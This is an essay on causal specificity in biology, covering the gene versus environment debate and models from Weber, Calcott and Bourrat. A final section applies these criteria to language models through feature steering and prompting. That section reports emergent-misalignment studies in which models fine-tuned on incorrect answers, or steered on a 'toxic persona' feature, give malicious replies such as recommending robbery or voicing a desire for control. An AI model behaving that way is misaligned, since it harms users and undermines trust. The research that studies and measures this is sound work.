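DNA and splicing both help determine a protein's sequence, but the causal parity thesis is about how organisms develop, and most traits arise many steps after proteins are made. The philosopher Frédérique Théry objected to Weber that the subject had changed from the phenotype (all of an organism's traits) to protein synthesis. Weber replies in a note that protein synthesis is part of development, so he thinks a special role in protein synthesis is enough for a special role in development, though perhaps not necessary.

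### From a protein to a wing

Weber's reply works if genes need only have a special role somewhere in development. Parity theorists can grant that genes have such a role. Griffiths already accepts that templates determine sequences in simple cells, but he can still deny that genes are special causes of a wing or a mating song. The reply would refute that denial only if a gene's specificity for a protein carried over to the trait.

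Measured in bits, specificity can shrink on the way to a trait but never grow. If a gene G affects a trait T only through a protein P, then

$$I(T;\hat{G}) \le I(P;\hat{G})$$

because gene variants that yield the same protein can't differ in their effect on the trait. How much specificity disappears depends on the trait. *Introduction: the genotype–phenotype map* points out that different genotypes often produce the same phenotype, because development is robust, and that one genotype can produce different phenotypes, because development is also plastic. In fruit flies, for example, Austin (2015), in *The Dispositional Genome*, cites studies in which temperature had fine-grained effects on the size of the wings and the number of bristles on the back.

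Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fly gene has 1,000 equally likely variants and that each yields a protein with a different sequence. At any given temperature, 990 of the variants leave the wings at the usual size and 10 make them smaller. The gene then has about 10 bits of specificity for the protein's sequence but only 0.08 bits for wing size. Now suppose that eight equally likely temperatures each lead to a different wing size in flies with an ordinary variant. In those flies, temperature has 3 bits of specificity for wing size, which makes it a more specific cause of wing size than the gene is, although it has no specificity for the protein's sequence.

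Weber's inference therefore fails as a general rule. His own procedure for selecting causes would pick temperature over this gene, because natural processes change the temperature and flies survive a range of temperatures.

A defender of genes could object that the example considers only one gene. Many genes affect a fly's wings, and enough changes to them would produce wings that no temperature could. That seems right, and over a long period of evolution, genetic changes could surely produce a wider range of wings than temperature could. But Weber compared causes over only a few mutations, to exclude changes that would never happen, and within that limit most mutations may leave the wings unchanged. Biologists would have to find out trait by trait which cause is more specific.

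Calcott agrees that even proving that genes are the most specific causes of proteins would be far from showing that they are specific for anything else. *Causal selection in context* makes the related point that specificity makes genes relevant to effects very close to DNA, so anyone explaining why genetic explanations are so popular has to consider effects much further away.

### A protein that sets off a body part

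Embryology offers a more direct argument for genes, because a single protein can be enough to start the growth of a whole body part. This happens through induction, in which some cells release a signal, such as a protein, that changes how neighbouring cells develop. The protein is an instructive cause if it determines what those neighbours become, and a permissive cause if it only sets off a process they could already carry out.

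The cluster of cells that Spemann and Mangold transplanted, which they called the organizer, turned out to be permissive. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart describe this as surprising because a simple signal leads to almost an entire organised embryo with hundreds of cell types. They think nobody has found a truly instructive signal of this kind, although Scott Gilbert, one of the biologists who criticised Schaffner's choice of worm, lists several.

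If the signal is that simple, the complexity of the outcome must come from somewhere else. Gilbert thinks it often comes from the genome. In a passage that Calcott quotes, Gilbert says developmental systems theorists were wrong to treat everything in an interaction as informationally equal, without asking which partner is instructive and which is permissive.

This is a better answer to Théry than Weber's, but it has a gap. The responding cells can form the body part because of their state, which includes their proteins and the chemical tags on their DNA as well as their genome. Cells elsewhere in the embryo have the same genome but may not respond to the signal. So showing that the signal is permissive isn't enough to show that the genome is the instructive cause.

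### Calcott's box of pins

Woodward compares permissive and instructive causes of the same effect, and suggests that the permissive ones are less specific. Calcott prefers to ask how one cause changes what the other does, which he calls a hierarchical analysis. In his example of a radio with eight stations, turning the switch on raises the dial's specificity for what one hears from 0 to 3 bits.

Calcott applies it to a model named after the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. The Waddington box is a board of pins with two slots at the top and four buckets at the bottom. A ball enters through a slot, bounces off the pins and lands in a bucket. The slots represent the presence or absence of an inducing chemical, the buckets represent cell types, and the layout of the pins represents the genome. Calcott simulated all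 3,306,664 layouts that satisfy some simple spacing rules. The table compares four of them, with the ball equally likely to enter either slot.

| Layout of pins | Left slot leads to | Right slot leads to | Specificity of slots for buckets | Entropy of buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | any bucket, more often 1 or 2 | any bucket, more often 3 or 4 | 0.18 bits | 1.99 bits |
| One funnel | bucket 3 | bucket 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
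| Divider | bucket 1 or 2 | bucket 3 or 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two funnels | bucket 2 | bucket 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The slots are equally specific with the divider and with two funnels, but only two funnels make them a reliable switch. Calcott calls a cause precise if its specificity equals the entropy of the effect:

$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E)$$

We can then be certain of the effect once we know how someone has set the cause. With one funnel the equation holds trivially, because the slots make no difference, so precision is interesting only where the cause has some influence. For Calcott, a permissive cause is a precise switch that depends on its background. Two slots could never control four buckets precisely, and they do control the outcome here only because the pins limit the ball to two buckets.

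The pins are instructive because they determine what the slots do. Calcott found that the possible layouts produce 5,683 different mappings from slots to buckets. If every layout is equally likely, the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for this mapping. If he had compared pins and slots as competing causes of which bucket is reached, the pins would have scored lower, with about 0.26 bits against 0.67 for the slots.

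Calcott thinks DNA resembles the pins mainly through its regulatory regions, which bind proteins called transcription factors and help control when and where a gene is active. DNA would then be specific for how cells respond to signals, which is closer to a trait than a protein's sequence is. Some evidence fits this idea. In *Toolbox Murders*, Pradeu describes how Barash and colleagues used hundreds of features of RNA to predict how the splicing of thousands of exons differs between tissues. Pradeu cites their work to support the view that genes depend on their context. But if features of the RNA sequence predict how splicing varies with the tissue, then the sequence, which the cell copied from DNA, helps determine the response to that context.

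Calcott stipulates that the pins represent the genome, so the model can't be evidence that the genome has this role. A developmental systems theorist could let some pins represent inherited chemical tags or molecules the mother left in the egg. The pins also stay fixed while an embryo develops and change only over evolutionary time. The 8.2 bits, like Weber's count of mutations, therefore measure what could vary in a lineage, not what differs between the cells of one embryo. Calcott himself says that specificity for developmental pathways falls short of specificity for the phenotype.

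### Bourrat's objection

Calcott claimed that none of Woodward's properties captures precision. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that this misreads Woodward, who has a second notion of specificity besides INF. This second notion is the ideal of one cause for one effect. Woodward allows it to be applied to the states of two variables as well, where it requires a one-to-one relation. Precision is half of that requirement, because it requires only that each state of the cause lead to a single state of the effect.

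Bourrat is right that Woodward had already covered precision. The second notion isn't needed to show this, because under INF the same state of a cause should not go with different states of the effect.

His positive proposal is less convincing. He thinks we can compare permissive and instructive causes as rivals after all by using two measures, mutual information and his normalised variation of information. The permissive cause should have less mutual information with the effect and a less one-to-one relation to it. With the eight-station radio, the switch does have less mutual information with what we hear than the dial does (1 bit against 1.5), but its relation to what we hear is slightly more one-to-one. The second ranking reverses only when there are ten settings, as with DNA and polymerase, and whether a signal is permissive shouldn't depend on a threshold like that.

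In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott admits that he had not dealt with Woodward's second notion but denies that this led him into error. He says that a robust switch must produce one definite outcome from many different starting conditions, so its relation to the outcome can be precise without being one-to-one.

His stronger argument concerns what embryologists mean by "permissive" and "instructive". Bourrat likens permissive causes to background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes to triggers, such as striking the match. But the organizer's signal was always a trigger, and it did not become a background condition when biologists discovered that it was permissive, so Bourrat's comparison can't be right for the case that made the distinction famous. It does fit some other uses. In an example Bourrat takes from Gilbert's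 textbook, the optic vesicle, part of the developing eye, is instructive because the neighbouring tissue does not become a lens without its signal, while the molecules that support the cells are permissive. There may be no single definition that covers everything biologists have meant by the two words.

In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-one Specificity*, Bourrat rejects Calcott's replies and denies that the Waddington box is a better model than an extended radio. He had suggested adding a second dial that changes which stations the first dial brings in, and letting chance partly determine what each setting does. The extended radio would behave like the box, but it would do so through a cause that changes what another cause does, which is the feature Calcott wanted philosophers to notice.

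### Position in the embryo

Cells with the same genome also develop differently depending on where they are. Developmental biologists use the term "positional information" for whatever in a cell's surroundings makes the difference, such as the concentration of a molecule that is high at one end of the embryo and falls towards the other. In a 2020 paper, *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity*, the philosopher Alan Love connected the two subjects.

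Cell differentiation is a good test case because the effect is part of development, not the sequence of a molecule. Imagine an embryo with eight regions of equal size, each with a different concentration of some molecule. Each concentration leads to a different cell type. The concentration then has 3 bits of specificity for cell type, so it works like a dial. If random fluctuations meant that cells responded only to whether the concentration was high or low, it would have 1 bit, like a switch. In either case, the genome has 0 bits when specificity is measured across the cells of this embryo, because they all have the same genome.

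Such a gradient would be a counterexample to the claim that only genes have fine-grained influence in development. It would be less of a problem for Calcott, because changes to regulatory DNA could alter which cell type each concentration leads to. The gradient could then be a specific cause of cell type while DNA was a specific cause of the relation between concentration and cell type.

### Three views of DNA in the whole organism

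Pradeu reads Griffiths and Stotz's *Genetics and Philosophy* as arguing mainly that genes are best conceived as tools and that they become causes only in a context. DNA is already present in the egg, but a gene contributes to development only when, for example, a hormone acts on a protein that then activates the gene. On this view, a stretch of DNA counts as a gene because of how the cell uses it. Since genes share causal specificity with many other factors, Griffiths and Stotz conclude that genes have no causal primacy.

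Pradeu thinks the thesis about context is important and easily forgotten by researchers. But on the interventionist account, which Griffiths and Stotz accept, every cause is a cause only under some background conditions. A hormone, for example, has no effect without cells that can respond to it. The thesis therefore refutes only the idea that genes produce traits by themselves, which nobody in this debate holds. It leaves open whether genes do something that hormones don't.

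Pradeu grants that others had already defended many of the book's main claims, and he thinks its contribution is the new data and arguments it offers for them. He objects that it almost entirely neglects developmental symbioses, in which an organism needs other species, such as microbes, to develop normally. He thinks these cases would have strengthened the book's conclusions. He also notes that Griffiths and Stotz don't say how to separate the factors that matter for understanding development from those that don't. This is a serious omission, because almost anything could otherwise count as context.

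Austin defends the opposite view, that the genome is first among equals. He begins with dispositions, which are properties such as flammability that bring about a certain result in certain conditions. The force of a strike and the amount of oxygen both affect how a match burns, but neither would have any effect if the match were not flammable. Austin calls the strike and the oxygen causally relevant and the flammability causally responsible, and he thinks that the responsible factor deserves to be called primary. He uses two tests to find it:

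- Without this factor, changes in the other factors would no longer change the effect.
- This factor determines how the other factors affect the outcome. An amount of salt that nourishes a human would kill a slug, for example, and the explanation lies in the two organisms and not in the salt.

Austin argues that the genome passes both tests for an organism's traits. Without the relevant genes, no change in transcription factors would make a difference to the trait. The same transcription factor can increase the activity of one gene and reduce that of another, so its effect depends on the gene. He thinks that when a fly's wings vary with temperature, the whole pattern of variation reflects a disposition of its genome.

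Oyama's parity of reasoning suggests the obvious reply that the environment passes the same tests. Austin anticipates this and says that when we change a genome and the trait changes, we have changed how the environment relates to the trait. He finds it implausible that changing the environment could likewise change how the genome relates to the trait, and leaves it to defenders of parity to show that it could.

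In Lewontin's plants, the variety that is shorter in the cold is taller in the warm, so temperature changes how variety relates to height just as much as variety changes how temperature relates to height. Austin could still argue that the genome is primary because environmental signals often affect a trait by changing which genes are active. But the proteins that detect a hormone also stand between the signal and the trait, and the hormone would have no effect without them. If that position makes the genome primary, it makes those proteins primary too.

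Vecchi takes a third view in *DNA is not an ontologically distinctive developmental cause*. The title contradicts Waters, who had set out to find situations in which DNA is such a cause. Vecchi prefers to focus on the capacities that DNA molecules manifest in a rich developmental setting rather than credit DNA with unique biochemical properties. This is close to Griffiths and Stotz's view, but Vecchi still considers DNA causally central, and for a better reason than its convenience for study. He also argues that evolution poses an important challenge to developmental constructionism, the view, in the tradition of Oyama, that organisms construct their traits anew in each generation from many resources.

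Experiments could settle parts of this dispute. Biologists could test Weber's inference for a particular trait by raising many genotypes in many environments and measuring how finely each factor controls the trait. The results wouldn't help Austin's argument, because whenever genotype changes the effect of environment, environment also changes the effect of genotype. Biologists could test Calcott's idea by moving a regulatory region from one species into the cells of another. If the gene it controls then followed the donor species' pattern of activity, this would support the view that DNA determines the response to signals. If the gene followed the host's pattern, this would suggest that the rest of the cell contributes more to the response.

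Evidence about DNA's role in evolution would have to come from following lineages over many generations. DNA would be central to how traits evolve if lasting differences in traits nearly always came from it, while differences due to chemical tags, nests or microbes faded after a few generations. This would be true even where temperature had finer control over the same traits within a single life.

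## Learned features, prompts and training data as causes of a model's behaviour

The definitions that Waters, Woodward and Weber developed for genes can also be applied to other systems with many necessary causes. One such system is a language model, a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. The weights then usually stay fixed, and each prompt produces activity in the network that generates a reply. The reply depends on the training data, the weights, the prompt and the activity. Yet researchers often explain the reply by citing a learned feature, a pattern of activity that they identify with a concept or function, much as geneticists cite a gene.

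Several works on neural networks start from interventionism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents Woodward's theory as a basis for finding the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. The philosopher Buckner and a co-author call interventionist methods a promising way to learn how networks process information. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) counts both inputs and the network's intermediate computations as causes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a single framework for tracing an output to parts of the input, training examples or components of the network. All of these causes pass the interventionist test, so the test alone cannot rank them, just as it could not rank DNA and polymerase. Criteria from philosophy of biology might rank them, but applying those criteria to prompts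 and features is an extrapolation.

### How researchers change a feature

At each layer of the network, the activity for one token is a list of thousands of numbers, h. Any one of these numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction corresponds to one feature. To steer the model, they add a multiple of one direction, d, and let the rest of the network run as usual:

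$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

Adding αd is almost an intervention in Woodward's sense, but he requires that the intervention alone set the value of the cause, and adding αd only shifts the value that the prompt produced. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp the feature to a chosen value instead, which fits the definition better. Either method may also disturb other causes, because the directions in the dictionary overlap, as there are far more of them than h has dimensions.

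Removing a feature can also mislead when several components would each be enough for an effect, a problem of overdetermination that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns about. Removing one component then leaves the effect in place, just as the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw.

### Waters' definition in two populations

First, suppose one fixed model is given a population of prompts, half beginning "The author" and half "The authors", and the effect is whether it continues with "writes" or "write". The weights are the same each time, so they are only potential difference makers. The noun is an actual difference maker, and so is any feature that carries its influence to the verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effects of swapping words and of changing features in a single causal framework. It gives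 the example of a feature that marks animate plural nouns and is partly responsible for a later plural verb. The noun and the feature lie on one causal path, like the fly's gene and its enzyme, and Waters' definition does not rank one above the other.

Models usually pick each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies, and the prompt can't fully explain the differences between them. It is therefore better to treat the probability of a reply, rather than the reply itself, as the effect. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) does something similar when it describes how a model's predicted probabilities vary with the words in its input.

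The second population consists of models trained on different data and given the same prompt. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI, created such a population in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o (trained them further on a smaller dataset), some on only the correct answers and others on only the incorrect ones, and gave every copy the same 44 test prompts. Copies trained on incorrect answers often gave malicious or unethical replies on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not behave like this.

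In that population, the answers in the training data are actual difference makers, and so are the weights they produced. Wang and colleagues chose the answers, so they intervened on the data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) distinguishes such interventions from selecting datasets that already have some property, because the selection may also favour a particular kind of source.

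| Population | Prompt | Data and weights | Feature on the causal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, many prompts | actual | potential | actual |
| Models trained on different data, one prompt | potential | actual | actual |
| One model, one prompt, a feature steered in some runs | potential | potential | actual |

The feature is an actual difference maker in every row because it comes late in the causal chain, and a late link varies whenever a change further up reaches it. This is not a reason to give the feature more weight, since by the same reasoning eye pigment would outrank the fly's gene. In the last row the feature is the only actual difference maker because the experimenters varied nothing else, as when geneticists breed flies that differ in one gene.

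### Steering compared with prompting

Waters uses specificity to choose between several actual difference makers. Measured in bits, a prompt is exactly as specific as the complete activity it produces. Let P be the prompt, A the activity at one layer for all the prompt's tokens, and Y the next token. The prompt determines A and affects Y only through A, so

$$I(Y;\hat{P}) = I(Y;\hat{A})$$

provided that interventions set A only to patterns the prompts would produce, and equally often. A feature is just one part of A. In practice, then, it matters how well researchers can control a model through single features.

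*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, another language model wrote a request to include the concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues strengthened the feature labelled with that concept, using the best of 14 strengths. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on including the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning) 0.615, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders 0.165.

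The gap is mostly about reliability. Both methods had the same 500 target concepts in each test (about 9 bits), but a prompt was much more likely to produce the target concept without spoiling the reply. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the feature labels were partly at fault. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features by matching them to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On Gemma-2-9B, these features scored close to LoRA but not to prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) narrows the gap differently, by adjusting the steering for each token to imitate what a successful prompt does. This method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remains stronger for complex instructions.

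On current evidence, a prompt usually gives finer control over the kind of reply a model produces than a single feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That training is also a reason not to credit the prompt alone, because it determined what prompts do, as the pins in Calcott's box determine what the slots do. Training data may therefore be a highly specific cause of how replies depend on prompts, even where it accounts for no difference between two replies from the same model.

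Prompts and steering can also work on the same internal quantity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say certain statements. They varied the number of examples in the prompt, up to 128, all answered in the manner of some persona, and also steered towards that persona with a direction computed from contrasting prompts. In their theory, the odds that the model answers in character depend on a sum:

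$$\log \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Here c is the persona, c′ is its absence, and x is the set of examples. Steering changes the first term on the right, and examples change the second. This model's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 with probabilities that Bigelow and colleagues had held out from the fitting.

If they are right, steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 1% only to about 7%. The share of a reply that is due to steering is then as ill-defined as the share of a plant's height that is due to its variety. However, each factor adds the same amount to the log odds regardless of the other, whereas no such scale exists for Lewontin's plants, because temperature can reverse the effect of variety.

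### Persona features and bad training data

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for those behind the misaligned replies. They selected 1,000 that were more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers and steered with each. The ten strongest included several connected with sarcasm and one, which they called the toxic persona, that activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

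*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time. In Gemma 3 27B, steering one feature in a well-behaved copy raised the rate to 62%. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering the best feature raised it to only 16%, lower than in any of the three copies fine-tuned on bad advice. Steering features drawn at random from those that had shifted most did almost nothing, so the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the network.

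The 62% doesn't show that the feature matters more than the data, because it compares the feature at its most effective strength with a few particular settings of the data. The two also aren't competing explanations if, as Wang and colleagues propose, fine-tuning produces misalignment by strengthening the feature.

Training data works rather like a switch for whether a model becomes misaligned, because bad advice in many different fields leads to the same broad result. Even reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, was enough to produce it. The data has a more specific effect on the kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

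They also mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Among the copies with little bad data, the feature's activity varied while the measured misalignment stayed at zero. The feature was therefore not yet an actual difference maker for that score, although it could still serve as a warning.

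Fine-tuning might be what embryologists call a permissive cause, a simple trigger for something the system could already do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this reading. It identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned copy of the model exists, and so presents them as a pre-existing cause rather than a description made after the fact. On this reading, the details of the persona come from the original training.

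Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the persona to the training data. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and accounts of domination near the top. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same pages did, at rates of up to about 10%, compared with about 4% for pairs generated from random pages in the same two models at one training setting. Content therefore made some difference, but so did its form or wording. The direct test would be to retrain a model without such pages, but they did not have the models' actual training data and lacked the resources to retrain. The original data is still the most likely source of the persona's detail. Because it does not vary among copies of one model, Waters'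 definition would not count it as an actual difference maker among them, just as it does not count the genome as one among the cells of a single embryo.

### Which settings of a feature are normal?

Weber counts only changes that natural processes could produce and that the organism could survive. The nearest equivalent for a network would be activity that an ordinary prompt could produce and that leaves the model working. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both impose something like the second condition by excluding steering strengths that make more than 10% of replies incoherent, but neither requires that an ordinary prompt could produce the activity.

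Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods of intervention, including one based on sparse autoencoders, push activity away from the patterns a network normally produces. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Abnormal activity can be harmless, for instance if later layers don't respond to the abnormal part. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which it leads to a wrong conclusion. Ordinary inputs of class A activate the first or second of three units. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one input of class B makes the network classify it as A, which apparently confirms that the network uses this difference. But the change works through the third unit, which no ordinary input activates.

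Gemma's rate of 62% could have arisen in a similar way, since a coherent reply does not show that the activity behind it was normal. Steering in the other direction may be better evidence. In Llama, fine-tuning on bad medical advice had weakened a feature connected with the assistant's role, and strengthening that feature cut misaligned replies from 23% to under 2%. An intervention that only restored the feature to its value in a well-behaved copy would meet Weber's first condition. But Vetter and colleagues chose steering strengths by their effect on behaviour, so they may have pushed the feature past that value. A better test of whether the feature explains the misalignment would be to set it in the original model to exactly the level it reaches after bad fine-tuning.

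Like the biologists in Baxter's example who engineer transfer RNA, someone who only wants to control a model has less reason to care about normal settings. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", but still value it as a way to check whether researchers have labelled a feature correctly.

### Where the comparison with genes fails

Two laboratories that sequence the same DNA molecule should get the same order of bases, but the features found in a model depend much more on the method used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model activity, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders that each learned about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. Paulo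 and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, not a list of the features the model really uses.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two autoencoders can evidently reconstruct the same activity about equally well while dividing it into different features.

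Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that networks do have basic features, and that small dictionaries should recover the most common ones while larger dictionaries should add rarer ones. In tests on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 recurred in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries agree more. Some common features may therefore be real divisions in the network's activity, while many of the rest depend on the method.

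Claims about what a direction causes depend less on the choice of autoencoder than counts of features do. If adding a certain direction makes a model misaligned, that is true whether or not another autoencoder would have included the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends judging a representation by the interventions it supports. But a claim that *one* feature is responsible, or that it has more bits of specificity than another, depends on how the autoencoder divided the model's activity into features.

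A clear label doesn't make a feature an important cause either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten features that respond to particular names. The most selective, for "Sid", responded 321 times as strongly to its name as to others, yet removing it had the second-smallest effect on the model's output. Across the ten features, selectivity and causal effect had a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it is a reason not to infer a feature's causal specificity from what it responds to.

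Features also come later in the causal chain than genes. A gene's sequence exists before the cell makes a protein, whereas a feature becomes active only once there is a prompt, which makes it more like a messenger RNA. The weights are a closer match for DNA. Developers copy them from one model to its fine-tuned successors, and a change to them can pass to later copies and affect their behaviour. Weights therefore come close to meeting even Weber's strict criterion for inheritance, although engineers do the copying.
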